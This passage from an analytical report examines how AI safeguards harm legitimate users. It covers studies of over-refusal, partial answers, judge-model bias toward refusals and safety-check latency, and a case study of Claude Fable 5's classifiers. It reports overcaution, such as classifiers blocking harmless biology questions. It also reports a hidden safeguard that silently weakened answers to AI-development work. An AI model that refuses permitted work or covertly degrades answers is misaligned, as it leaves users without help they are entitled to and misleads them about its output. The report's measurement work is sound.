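Yuan and colleagues tested this on two pairs of models. The controlled pair differed only in the type of safety training. The production pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but also differed in many other ways. The roughly 9,000 test prompts came from ChatGPT users and concerned sensitive subjects, with about two thirds on illicit behaviour. A judge model classified each prompt's apparent intent as benign, dual-use or malicious from the text alone. It also labelled each answer safe or unsafe and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. The published helpfulness averages cover only safe answers.

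| Prompts | Models | Share of safe answers | Helpfulness of safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Controlled pair | About the same | Small rise |
| Dual-use | Controlled pair | Rise | Small rise |
| Malicious | Controlled pair | About the same | Rise of more than 1 point |
| Biology risks (620 prompts) | Controlled pair | About the same | Rise of about 0.5 points |
| Dual-use | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking | Rise of 9 percentage points | Rise |
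| Malicious | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking | Rise of 10 percentage points | Rise |

The selection trap takes an unusual form here because the average leaves out unsafe answers rather than refusals. Refusals count as safe and stay in with a score of 1, so a model can't raise its score by refusing hard requests. But the two models give unsafe answers to different prompts, so their averages cover different sets of requests.

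Suppose that the older model responds to 100 dual-use prompts with 40 full and safe answers, which score 4 for helpfulness, 30 refusals, which score 1, and 30 full but unsafe answers. Its average helpfulness on safe answers is (40 × 4 + 30 × 1) / 70, or 2.71. The newer model differs only in replacing the 30 unsafe answers with safe partial ones that score 3, so its average is 2.80. Measured helpfulness rises, although no user got a more helpful answer and 30 got a less helpful one. If the unsafe answers had been included in the average with a score of 4, helpfulness would have fallen from 3.10 to 2.80.

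The paper's example, a neutrally worded question about a pyrotechnic charge, fits this pattern. The question asks for the current, battery type, wire length, circuit resistance and chance of a misfire. o3 gave the specifications. GPT-5 declined to give figures, but mentioned the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. If the judge labelled o3's answer unsafe, it would not count towards o3's average, but GPT-5's partial answer would count towards GPT-5's. For a licensed pyrotechnician, GPT-5's answer is clearly worse. OpenAI might reply that o3 should never have given those details, which is fair if one accepts its policy. The average would then measure how helpful the model is within that policy, rather than how much help users lose because of it.

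Differences in which prompts the averages cover probably don't explain most of the result. On malicious prompts, the two models in the controlled pair had similar shares of safe answers, and the rise of more than one point is far too large to come from a small difference in coverage. So is the half-point rise on biology. For the production pair, the extra safe answers to dual-use prompts might make up a tenth of those in GPT-5's average, and if they scored half a point above the others, they would raise it by only 0.05. The small gains are harder to judge, because an effect of that size could account for a good part of them. Similar shares of safe answers also don't guarantee that both models answered the same prompts safely.

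Yuan and colleagues could remove the doubt by comparing helpfulness on the prompts that both models answered safely, and by separately counting the full answers that became partial ones. Their human evaluation also helps. Three to five reviewers saw both models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with the names hidden and the order random. Reviewers preferred the safe-completion model for helpfulness in 53% of the controlled comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%. For GPT-5 and o3, the figures were 56% and 32%. The paper doesn't mention limiting these win rates to safe answers. If unsafe answers were included, the preference can't be a result of scoring only the safe ones.

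Still, the win rates combine benign, dual-use and malicious prompts. The largest gains in the automated scores came on malicious prompts, where a model that used to refuse outright now offers some safe information. Those prompts could account for most of the wins even if answers to benign requests had barely changed. The intent classifier was cautious, however, so some of the "malicious" prompts may have come from ordinary users, who would also benefit. Reviewers also rated each answer's safety before comparing helpfulness, which may have influenced their choices.

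The most relevant result for ordinary users is the small rise on benign prompts in the controlled pair. It suggests that safe-completion training hurts them less than refusal training does, at least on sensitive subjects. It doesn't measure how much safety training hurts them overall, because both models had some. Measuring that would require a third model with no safety training, which a company could test privately but would have good reason not to release.

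### What general benchmarks miss

Developers often cite scores on standard capability tests as evidence that a safeguard does no harm. These tests can reveal severe damage, as with the cruder version of Miao and colleagues' steering, but they can miss large changes in how a model treats people.

Kim and Kim fine-tuned several base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 examples of how to handle harmful requests. Each safety example had a stock refusal followed by an explanation in one version of the training data, and only the explanation in another. The resulting Llama 3.1 8B models had nearly identical averages on six capability benchmarks, 54.08 and 53.25 respectively. But the model trained with stock refusals complied with only 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 71% for the other. Its response to a question about how to blow up a balloon was an apology and a statement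 that it couldn't help with anything that might cause harm.

Individual benchmarks were also noisy. On MMLU, Llama scored 52.3% with stock refusals and 46.5% without them, while Mistral 7B scored 46.6% with them and 50.9% without. If scores can move by about five points in either direction, a benchmark won't reveal that a safeguard makes every answer slightly worse.

A benchmark can also be too hard to show a loss of capability. The models that Sam and colleagues trained scored between 19.7% and 22.9% on CommonsenseQA, which is about what guessing would achieve with five options per question. They solved only 4.9% to 7.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The researchers saw no obvious loss of capability from earlier safety training, but scores this low left little room for a decline.

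A paper's choice of which results to highlight also matters. Miao and colleagues' main chart of general ability shows Llama's MMLU score, which rose from 58.4% to 60.3%, and Qwen's score on a summarisation test, which barely changed. A later table shows that Qwen's MMLU score fell from 65.0% to 61.5% with the same method, a modest loss but larger than Llama's gain.

Even a precise benchmark may miss changes in answer quality, because most of these tests check only whether the model picks the right option or gets the right number. A correct answer gets full marks whether it comes with a friendly explanation, a lecture or paragraphs of warnings. Multiple-choice questions also supply the possible answers, so they can't show whether a model has started to leave out details in the answers it writes itself.

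Omitted detail is easier to measure with a checklist. Before the test, someone who knows the subject lists what a good answer should contain, and a rater then checks which items appear in each condition. The pyrotechnics question would have five items, and GPT-5's reply would score badly despite being polite and well organised. The rater can count warnings separately and mark whether each one is relevant. The scores then depend much less on the judge's preference for length, although somebody still has to decide what belongs on the list.

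Answer quality is hardest to compare in long conversations. A small omission in one reply may cause trouble only several messages later, and a warning that seems reasonable once becomes tiresome the tenth time. The judge in Yuan and colleagues' study had instructions to grade only the last reply, so it couldn't detect effects that build up over a conversation. Replaying whole conversations doesn't quite work either, because the user's later messages respond to the original answers. One alternative is to give a person or a simulated user the same goal in both conditions, then record whether they reach it and how many messages it takes.

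## Studies of how users respond to refusals, partial answers and delays

Judge models and checklists only estimate how useful an answer is to someone. Researchers have also studied how people rate replies, which of two replies they choose, and whether they leave. This evidence has its own bias, because people tend to like getting an answer, even a wrong or dangerous one.

### Five replies to the same request

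In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people in the United States each rated eight chatbot replies, 3,840 in total. Participants were told beforehand why they were supposedly asking. For example, an identically worded request for classic jokes came either from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone looking for jokes to turn against certain groups.

GPT-4o wrote all the replies in advance, in five styles: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offered a safer related topic, a vague partial answer, and a full answer. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration. Everyone saw each style of refusal once, so there were about 480 ratings per style.

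Full answers received the best ratings and flat refusals the worst. Partial answers lowered positive ratings by less than half as much as flat refusals did. Explanations and redirections rated between partial answers and flat refusals, with explanations slightly higher than redirections.

The supposed motive made almost no difference overall, and participants preferred full answers even when playing someone malicious. They also reacted more negatively to a refusal in that role than in a harmless one. A developer that optimised only for user satisfaction would therefore help the people its safeguard was meant to stop.

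The result for partial answers also needs some caution. The researchers defined them as deliberately vague replies with no refusal wording, so the user isn't told that anything is missing. The best-liked way of withholding help therefore comes close to hidden degradation. Participants also rated each reply immediately and never had to use it. A real humorist might be satisfied with general remarks about old jokes at first, but find them inadequate when writing the book.

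The participants were also playing a role, so a refusal cost them nothing. The researchers couldn't confirm that everyone stayed in character.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each evaluated 18 replies from a system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Some refusals came with an explanation. People were most satisfied with true answers, then false answers, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. Explanations made occasional refusals more acceptable, but not frequent ones.

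Refusing also didn't make users see the system's other answers as more accurate. In these refusals, the system cited missing or conflicting information rather than safety, and people may react differently to being told that a request is harmful.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Votes from Chatbot Arena suggest that users dislike ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or morals, more than technical ones, which cite limits such as having no access to live data. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons in which a user wrote one prompt, saw replies from two models, and picked the better one or declared a tie. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which reached 88% accuracy. It separates the two kinds of refusal and classes replies that voice a reservation but still attempt the task as disclaimers.

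Normal answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals won 16% and ethical refusals won 8%. Technical refusals won 13% of their comparisons against normal answers, and ethical refusals won 4%.

Judge models favor ethical refusals much more often than users do. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs, and ethical refusals won 31% and 27% of the time. This is nearly four times the users' rate, partly because the judges declared fewer ties. Users declared a tie in 31% of comparisons involving a normal answer, GPT-4o in 9% and Llama in 3%, which left more wins for every kind of reply when the models judged. The table leaves out ties and shows the share of the remaining comparisons that each kind of reply won, calculated from the published rates.

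| Reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The judges still favour ethical refusals more than twice as much as users do, but roughly agree with users about everything else. After adjustment for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of competing reply, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users and 12 with GPT-4o. A test that uses such a judge to score answer quality will probably understate how much users dislike refusals.

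This preference may also affect training. *Let Them Down Easy!* tested five reward models, which score replies during training, and GPT-4o as a judge. These judges often ranked partial answers lowest of the refusal styles, and several ranked flat refusals highest when the motive was malicious. The nine chat models in the same study seldom gave partial answers. In 2026, Li and colleagues found that most models still gave ethical reasons for refusing, the kind of refusal users penalised most.

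The users aren't necessarily right, however. Some of these prompts deserved a refusal, and someone who wanted hateful text will naturally vote for the model that wrote it. The 8% therefore combines correct refusals with mistaken ones. Pasch found that users were more forgiving of refusals when the prompt was highly sensitive. The figure also comes from people who had gone to a website to compare chatbots, rather than from people using one for work, such as nurses or security analysts.

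### Whether a conversation recovers

Users can explain themselves and try again after a refusal, but studies that collect ratings or votes on a single reply don't capture this. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models become more helpful after such an explanation. Gemini 3 Flash, rather than real users, wrote the follow-up messages according to a script, and human annotators judged 82% of a sample of them natural.

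The test starts from 398 requests that look harmful, each paired with a harmless purpose. In one, a user taking a marketing course asks how to impersonate a celebrity on Instagram. The simulated user can clarify by explaining the purpose, asking again with the purpose included, or moving to a related question. The user can also follow up without adding information, by pushing back, rewording the request, stalling ("Hmm, let me think") or just acknowledging the reply. The researchers built 5,970 conversations from these follow-ups, averaging four model replies each.

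They scored helpfulness with a checklist for each request. Several models first answered the request with its harmless purpose stated, and a filter removed harmful answers. Other models then broke the remaining answers into yes-or-no items, merged them, and removed any item that could enable misuse. The lists averaged 18 items. A judge model checked every item against every reply separately, and the score for a conversation was

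U = (items supplied in at least one reply) / (all items on the list)

so a model gets no extra credit for repeating itself. A separate judge rated each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful.

The table shows six of the models. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of checklist items supplied, and the last gives the percentage of conversations containing a harmful reply.

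| Model | First reply | One reply, purpose stated at the start | Conversation without clarification | Conversation with clarification | Harmful: first reply → clarified conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 15.3 | 52.5 | 5.6 → 28.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.2 | 35.7 | 17.8 | 37.0 | 13.9 → 31.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 28.5 | 49.9 | 7.9 → 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6 | 67.6 | 44.1 | 66.3 | 24.9 → 65.8 |
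| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 49.6 | 75.2 | 9.4 → 65.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.6 | 72.1 | 48.6 | 74.8 | 7.8 → 27.0 |

Every model supplied much more when the first message stated the purpose, so the low scores for first replies don't come from a lack of knowledge. After clarification, 13 of the 14 models ended with a higher score than in the single reply with the purpose stated, and DeepSeek-V3.1 fell just short. Zheng and colleagues conclude that building up context over a conversation works better than stating the purpose at the start. That doesn't quite follow, because the conversations gave each model about four replies to cover the list instead of one. Conversations without clarification are a fairer comparison, since their lengths varied just as much. Clarified conversations scored 17 to 37 percentage points higher than these, depending on the model, which is still a large effect.

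The paper's "recovery rate" is easy to misread as the share of lost help that a model recovered. It divides the gain since the first reply by a benchmark, the score with the purpose stated. GPT-5-mini's rate is only 51.6%, even though its final score was above the benchmark. Dividing the gain by the gap between the first reply's score and the benchmark would give about 108%.

Explaining the purpose worked best. The model's replies then covered 16.4 points more of the checklist than its average reply. Asking again with the purpose included gave 14.9 points more, but raised the harmfulness score more than twice as much as explaining the purpose did. Replies to pushback and rewording fell 7.1 points below average. Stalling and bare acknowledgements did worst. The researchers suggest that models treat users who disengage as suspicious, but a simpler explanation is that a message like "I see,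 okay" doesn't ask for anything.

Recovery also made harmful replies more common, by 4.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Part of the rise comes from the scoring method, because each conversation gets the score of its most harmful reply and longer conversations have more chances to produce one. But an attacker could type the same explanation as the marketing student, so a model that recovers easily isn't necessarily better.

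Suppose two models each refuse 10% of benign requests at first, and half of the refused users explain themselves. One model then helps 90% of those users and the other helps 10%. The share of requests that never get an answer is

L = r(1 − sk)

where r is the first-turn refusal rate, s is the share of refused users who clarify, and k is the share of those who then get help. L is 5.5% for the first model and 9.5% for the other, but a first-turn test scores both at 10%. It also misses conversations that begin with a vague answer and never improve, because they contain no refusal to count. Llama 4 Maverick supplied only 37% of the checklist even after clarification.

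Unlike real users, the simulated users never gave up. Kireyev's analysis of chat logs gives a little evidence that the style of a refusal affects whether people continue. With one version of GPT-4 Turbo, terse refusals lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. That fits the experiments on explanations, although the model may have written its longer refusals to different kinds of prompts. The effect also depends on the users. Refusals by GPT-4o lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 points in a general sample of traffic and by 2.9 in a sample with a higher share of risky prompts.

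People who stop using a service also drop out of its satisfaction surveys. If 900 of a service's 1,000 users rate it 6 out of 7, and the 100 it keeps refusing by mistake rate it 2, the average is 5.6. If 60 of the unhappy users leave before the survey, the average rises to about 5.8, and if all 100 leave, it reaches 6. A developer can reduce this problem by asking for a rating straight after a random sample of replies, including refusals, and by following up with people who have left, though those with the worst experience will probably still be the least willing to answer.

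### Waiting for a safety check

A safeguard can also cost users time. The delay depends on when the check happens as well as how long it takes. *SentGuard* (2026), which describes a classifier that checks answers sentence by sentence, gives formulas for three arrangements. If T is the time the model needs to write the answer, D the time for one check and M the number of sentences, the total times are:

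- check once, after the whole answer: T + D
- stop after every sentence to check it: T + MD
- check each sentence while the model writes the next: T + D + (M − 1) × max(0, D − T/M)

The paper's average answer has 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and checking a sentence takes 36 milliseconds (ms) on average. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the model takes 3.2 seconds to write the answer. Pausing the model to check each sentence adds 576 ms. Checking each sentence while the model writes the next adds only 36 ms, because a sentence takes 200 ms to write and so only the final check delays the answer.

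Checking once at the end also adds just 36 ms, but if the system holds back the text until then, the user sees an empty screen for more than three seconds. With sentence-by-sentence checking, the user could see the first sentence after about a quarter of a second. Developers should therefore report the time to the first visible text as well as the total time.

*ADTGuard* (2026) reports that its safeguard delayed the first token by 22 to 25 ms and lengthened the total time by about 12%, or 2.4 seconds for an answer of 1,024 tokens. With a short prompt, the wait for the first token rose by 87%, but only from 25 to 46 ms, which hardly anyone would notice. The extra 2.4 seconds may not bother someone who reads more slowly than the text appears, but they delay a program that needs the whole answer before its next step.

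Other published measurements are also short, but they cover different things.

| Safeguard | What the researchers timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Protect* (2025) | Median time to a safety label | 65 ms for text, 107 ms for images |
| *Predict, Don't React* (2026) | Average time per decision, for several classifiers | 2.4 to 9.5 ms |
| *Persona Guardrail* (2026) | One classifier call, without network or application time | Median 19 to 25 ms, 90th percentile 57 to 61 ms |

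The slow cases matter more to users than these typical figures suggest. Suppose a safeguard adds 20 ms to 94% of requests and 3 seconds to the other 6%. The mean delay is about 200 ms, which no user experiences. The median of 20 ms and the 95th percentile of 3 seconds, where the slowest 5% of requests begins, together describe the delays much better. If slow requests occur independently, 71% of sessions with 20 requests include at least one.

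Such a pattern is quite plausible for a two-stage system. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers send about 5.5% of traffic to a second, slower check, so any noticeable delay could fall almost entirely on those requests. These requests would also tend to look risky, so the same professionals who get more refusals might get slower answers too. A developer could check this by reporting delay separately for requests that go to the second stage.

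Averages can also hide stalls within an answer. In *Predict, Don't React*, the faster of two language models produced a token every 9.8 ms, and the slowest classifier needed 9.5 ms per decision. The classifier keeps up on average, but the margin is so small that a few slow decisions in a row would probably delay the text.

### Answers that stop midway

Repeated checking gives a safeguard more chances to interrupt a harmless answer. If it checks each sentence once, and each check independently has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a 16-sentence answer has a 0.8% chance of being cut off and a 100-sentence report has a 4.9% chance. Both figures would be lower if false alarms tended to occur in the same answers, but long answers would still be at greater risk.

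Stopping an answer partway can be worse for the user than refusing immediately, because the user has already waited and started reading. A useful report would give the share of benign answers that the safeguard stops, how much text the user had seen by then, and whether that text stays on the screen. It should also exclude interrupted answers from the ordinary timing figures, because an answer that stops after one second instead of ten lowers the average response time and can make a safeguard that interrupts more often appear faster.

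## Claude Fable 5: what users and testers observed after release

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, and classifiers screened requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Claude Mythos 5 had some of those classifiers turned off and was available only to a small group of vetted organisations. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was notified. In its launch post, Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

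That is probably right for people using Anthropic's apps, but programmers who used Fable 5 through the API had a different experience. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that a flagged API request failed by default, with a reason attached, and that Opus 4.8 answered only if the developer had set up a fallback. A flag that led to a slightly weaker answer in the app could therefore leave a developer's software with no answer.

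Anthropic admitted that the classifiers were too broad. To release the model quickly, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones, and promised to narrow the classifiers later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Anthropic calls the blocks on harmless requests, such as a question about photosynthesis, false positives, as would a biology teacher. They would not count as mistakes under the rule that a request is benign if the developer's policy allows an answer, because Anthropic meant to block those requests.

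### What "95% of sessions" means

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. It described this as early data, so the figure presumably covers customers who had access before the release. Fewer than 5% of sessions did involve a fallback, but the classifiers were right to act in some of them, so 5% isn't a false-positive rate.

The figure also doesn't show how much of each session the fallback affected. If every session had 20 requests, a session rate of 5% could mean that the classifiers diverted anywhere from 0.25% of all requests (one per affected session) to 5% (every request in those sessions).

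For some users, the classifiers diverted every request. Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who gave Fable 5 authorised work that involved exploiting software flaws in several steps. Opus 4.8 took over on every turn. O'Reilly considered this a success for the safeguard because it had held up under sustained pressure. But it also means that a professional who tests clients' systems with their permission would be paying for Fable 5 and getting only Opus 4.8's answers for that work.

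Other users triggered the classifiers with much more ordinary requests. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports about blocked benign messages, help with a security architect's résumé, and software for managing laboratories that do no research. Anthropic had admitted to fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, not to blocking greetings at that rate. Bug reports like these help identify what triggers a classifier, but they can't show how often it happens, because people rarely report requests that worked.

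### How often testers saw a fallback

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, tested Fable 5 before its release with the fallback switched on. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, in the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. A separate Artificial Analysis (2026) post reported fallbacks on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, its test of office-style work. The Decoder reports a 9% rate on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, and adds that diverted requests still counted towards the bill.

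*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a much higher rate on Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks for agents: the safeguards activated on about 35% of them. The article's chart of fallback rates shows 100% for ProgramBench, a programming test. The article also reports that Vals AI, another testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

| Requests tested | Unit | Share diverted or refused | Source |
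|---|---|---|---|
| Early use of Fable 5 | Sessions | Under 5% | Anthropic |
| GDPval-AA | Tasks | 2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Intelligence Index | Tasks | About 8% | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Tasks | 9% | The Decoder |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks | About 35% | *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Questions | Nearly 100% | *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* |

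None of these figures contradicts Anthropic's launch figure of 5%. A test with a lot of science will have more fallbacks than typical office work, and the 2% fallback rate on GDPval-AA fits the launch figure quite well.

Task length could also explain part of the range, since a long task gives the classifiers more chances to flag something. But the flags on Agents' Last Exam were on science questions, so subject probably mattered more than length. Someone who uses Fable 5 for long scientific tasks can expect a rate much closer to 35% than to 5%.

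A data storage rule meant to improve Fable 5's safeguards also made the model harder to test from outside. Anthropic required all Fable 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days, partly to investigate attacks and partly to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, a well-known tester that keeps its questions secret, declined to send them on those terms, so it didn't run its usual evaluation.

### Two scores for the same answers

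Vals AI ran its tests with the fallback on and then calculated a second score that counted every refusal by Fable 5 as a failure. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

Both pairs of scores follow from the same two formulas:

score with fallback = (1 − d)a + db

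score with refusals as failures = (1 − d)a

Here d is the share of questions that the classifiers divert, a is Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answers itself, and b is Opus 4.8's accuracy on the diverted ones. The difference between the scores is db, the share of all questions that were diverted and that Opus 4.8 then got right. On GPQA Diamond the difference is 37.6%, so the classifiers must have diverted at least 37.6% of the questions. If Opus 4.8 got 93% of the diverted questions right, the classifiers diverted about 40%. The overall scores differ by 0.22 points, so diverted questions probably contributed well under 1% of the weighted total.

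A student using the app would have had 93% of those science questions answered correctly, some of them by Opus 4.8, while a company whose software called the API with no fallback would have had 56%. Anyone who compares models only by the higher score could badly overestimate how many correct answers such a company will get.

Neither score measures how much accuracy users lost because Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place. That loss is d(c − b), where c is the accuracy Fable 5 would have had on the diverted questions, and Vals AI could not observe c. On GPQA Diamond, the loss can't have exceeded about 6.8 points, because the blended score was already 93.18%. The exam is fairly easy for both models, so it isn't much use for detecting the difference between them.

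### The diverted tasks on Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam looks more promising, because the models do much worse on it, which leaves more room for a difference to show. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. This gap of 5.2 percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of the fallback, because the two groups contain different tasks. The classifiers picked out science problems, which might be harder or easier than the rest for either model. The published results are consistent with Fable 5 being able to pass 17.6% of the diverted tasks by itself, in which case the fallback made no difference to the pass rate, or 30%, in which case the fallback lowered it by 12.4 points on those tasks.

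Results for a third model, GPT-5.5, help a little in estimating the effect of fallbacks. It passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0% of the full set. If 35% of tasks were diverted, GPT-5.5 must have passed about 24.4% of those, so they were no harder for it than the others. If Fable 5 had followed the same pattern, it would have passed about 23.4% of the diverted tasks instead of 17.6%. By this estimate, fallbacks lowered the pass rate by roughly 6 percentage points on the diverted tasks and 2 points over the whole exam.

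This estimate is rough. Fable 5 might be better at science, relative to its other skills, than GPT-5.5 is, and then the true loss in performance would be larger. The 17.6% for Opus 4.8 also partly reflects Fable 5's work, since some tasks switched models partway through. With 1,000 tasks in total, the 5.2-point gap would have a standard error of about 2.6 points.

The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the pass rates of 17.6% on those tasks and 22.8% on the rest should combine to 21.0%, but the reported figure for the full set is 22.0%, which would require a diverted share of about 15%. Perhaps the 35% counts tasks with any flag and the evaluators used a narrower definition for the scores. With a 15% share, the same reasoning gives an estimated drop in pass rate of about 6.5 points on diverted tasks and 1 point overall.

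Running Mythos 5 on the diverted tasks alone could settle the question, because it would show what the same model can do without the switch. Comparing the two results task by task would keep differences in task difficulty from affecting the comparison. Anthropic could easily do this, but outside testers couldn't because they had no access to Mythos 5.

### A test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test that nobody seems to have reviewed, illustrates how much the mix of subjects can affect a false-positive rate. It sent the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 (36%), including all 15 in high-school biology. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes.

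That 36% average gives every subject equal weight, but nobody's requests are spread evenly across subjects. The last two columns below give weights for two hypothetical users.

| Subject | Blocked | Weight in the test | General user | Biology student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 12.5% | 1% | 50% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 12.5% | 0.5% | 20% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 12.5% | 2% | 5% |
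| Virology | 11 of 15 | 12.5% | 0% | 5% |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security | 0 of 60 | 50% | 96.5% | 20% |
| **Share of requests blocked** | | **36%** | **2.4%** | **68%** |

With these weights, the general user would have about one request in 40 blocked and the student about two in three.

The small sample makes the general user's estimate less certain than the student's. None of the 60 questions in the last group of subjects was blocked, but the true rate there could still be about 5%. Since that group makes up nearly all of the general user's requests, as many as 7% of their requests could be blocked overall. All 15 high-school biology questions were blocked, which fits a true rate as low as about 82%. Even at that rate, 59% of the student's requests would be blocked.

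The headline rate also counts all 43 blocks as false positives, although the test included virology as a subject where flags were expected. People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions and tell them to reply with a single letter. The classifiers might respond differently to a student who pastes in a paragraph of notes and asks for an explanation.

The blocks appeared as error messages, even though Claude Code normally switched to Opus 4.8 automatically after a block. This might be because the test ran each question as a separate command with no person at the keyboard. If one of several agents working together fails this way on a harmless biology question, the whole run may halt.

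The classifiers blocked none of the computer security questions, while O'Reilly's practical work triggered them on every turn. They may have been detecting attempts to carry out attacks rather than knowledge about them. The biology classifier seems to have covered the whole subject, as Anthropic later said it had intended.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that, unlike a biology fallback, took effect without notice, so no count of fallbacks could include it. The original system card mentioned measures to limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage the day after the release.

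Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The first number sounds negligible, but the second shows how concentrated the effect was. If every organisation sends the same amount of traffic, the affected ones account for less than 0.1% of it. The share of their requests that the safeguard degrades is therefore at least

0.03% / 0.1% = 30%

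Organisations that build AI models may well send more requests than most. If the affected ones sent ten times the average, the minimum would be 3%, and if they sent a hundred times the average, it would be 0.3%. Anthropic could have published the share for each affected organisation, which would have been more informative than the share of all traffic.

A general test of answer quality would almost certainly have missed the effect. A random sample of 5,000 requests would contain one or two affected ones. If the safeguard lowered each affected answer's quality by 3 points on a 10-point scale, the average over all traffic would fall by 0.0009 points. To find the effect, a tester would have to suspect that the safeguard affected AI development tasks, write a set of them, and compare Fable 5's answers with Mythos 5's. Without Mythos 5, the best sign would be Fable 5 doing worse than Opus 4.8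 on these tasks but better on everything else.

Hidden degradation can also harm a user more than a refusal would. An engineer who gets poor advice about a training run might blame their own design and spend a week changing it. A researcher measuring how well AI models can do AI research might record a deliberately weakened answer as Fable 5's best. Either would have known to use something else if the model had visibly refused.

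Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting these requests and for hiding the restriction. It restricted them because it worried about speeding up AI development in general, and about helping rival companies build models that were as dangerous as its own but lacked comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the ban does little to stop the companies most willing to ignore it.

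The case for keeping the safeguards invisible was more practical. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way round it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly". The company could therefore release the model sooner and with very few false positives.

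This argument has some merit, because a classifier that nobody is trying to evade doesn't need to block as many harmless requests as a precaution. But the targets were AI developers, who compare models for a living and are probably the customers most likely to notice. Users also can't report a false positive they can't see, so only Anthropic could have judged whether there were "very few".

The policy lasted about two days. After what Willison calls a huge outcry, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. API customers would get a refusal with a reason, so they could count the refusals. On June 11, Anthropic revised the system card to match. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely.

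Making the safeguard visible may have caused it to affect more harmless requests than before. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Most users would probably accept that, since they could now see each intervention and take the request elsewhere.

### Suspension and a stricter classifier

The public could use the launch version of Fable 5 for only about three days. On June 12, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack.

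Fable 5 returned with an extra classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more, so the launch figure of under 5% of sessions may not hold after July 1.

Even a small increase in coding fallbacks could matter, because coding is one of Fable 5's main uses. If, for example, half of all sessions involve coding and 2% involve biology, a rise of 2 percentage points in the coding fallback rate would add 1 point to the overall rate. The biology fallback rate would have to rise by 50 points to have the same effect.

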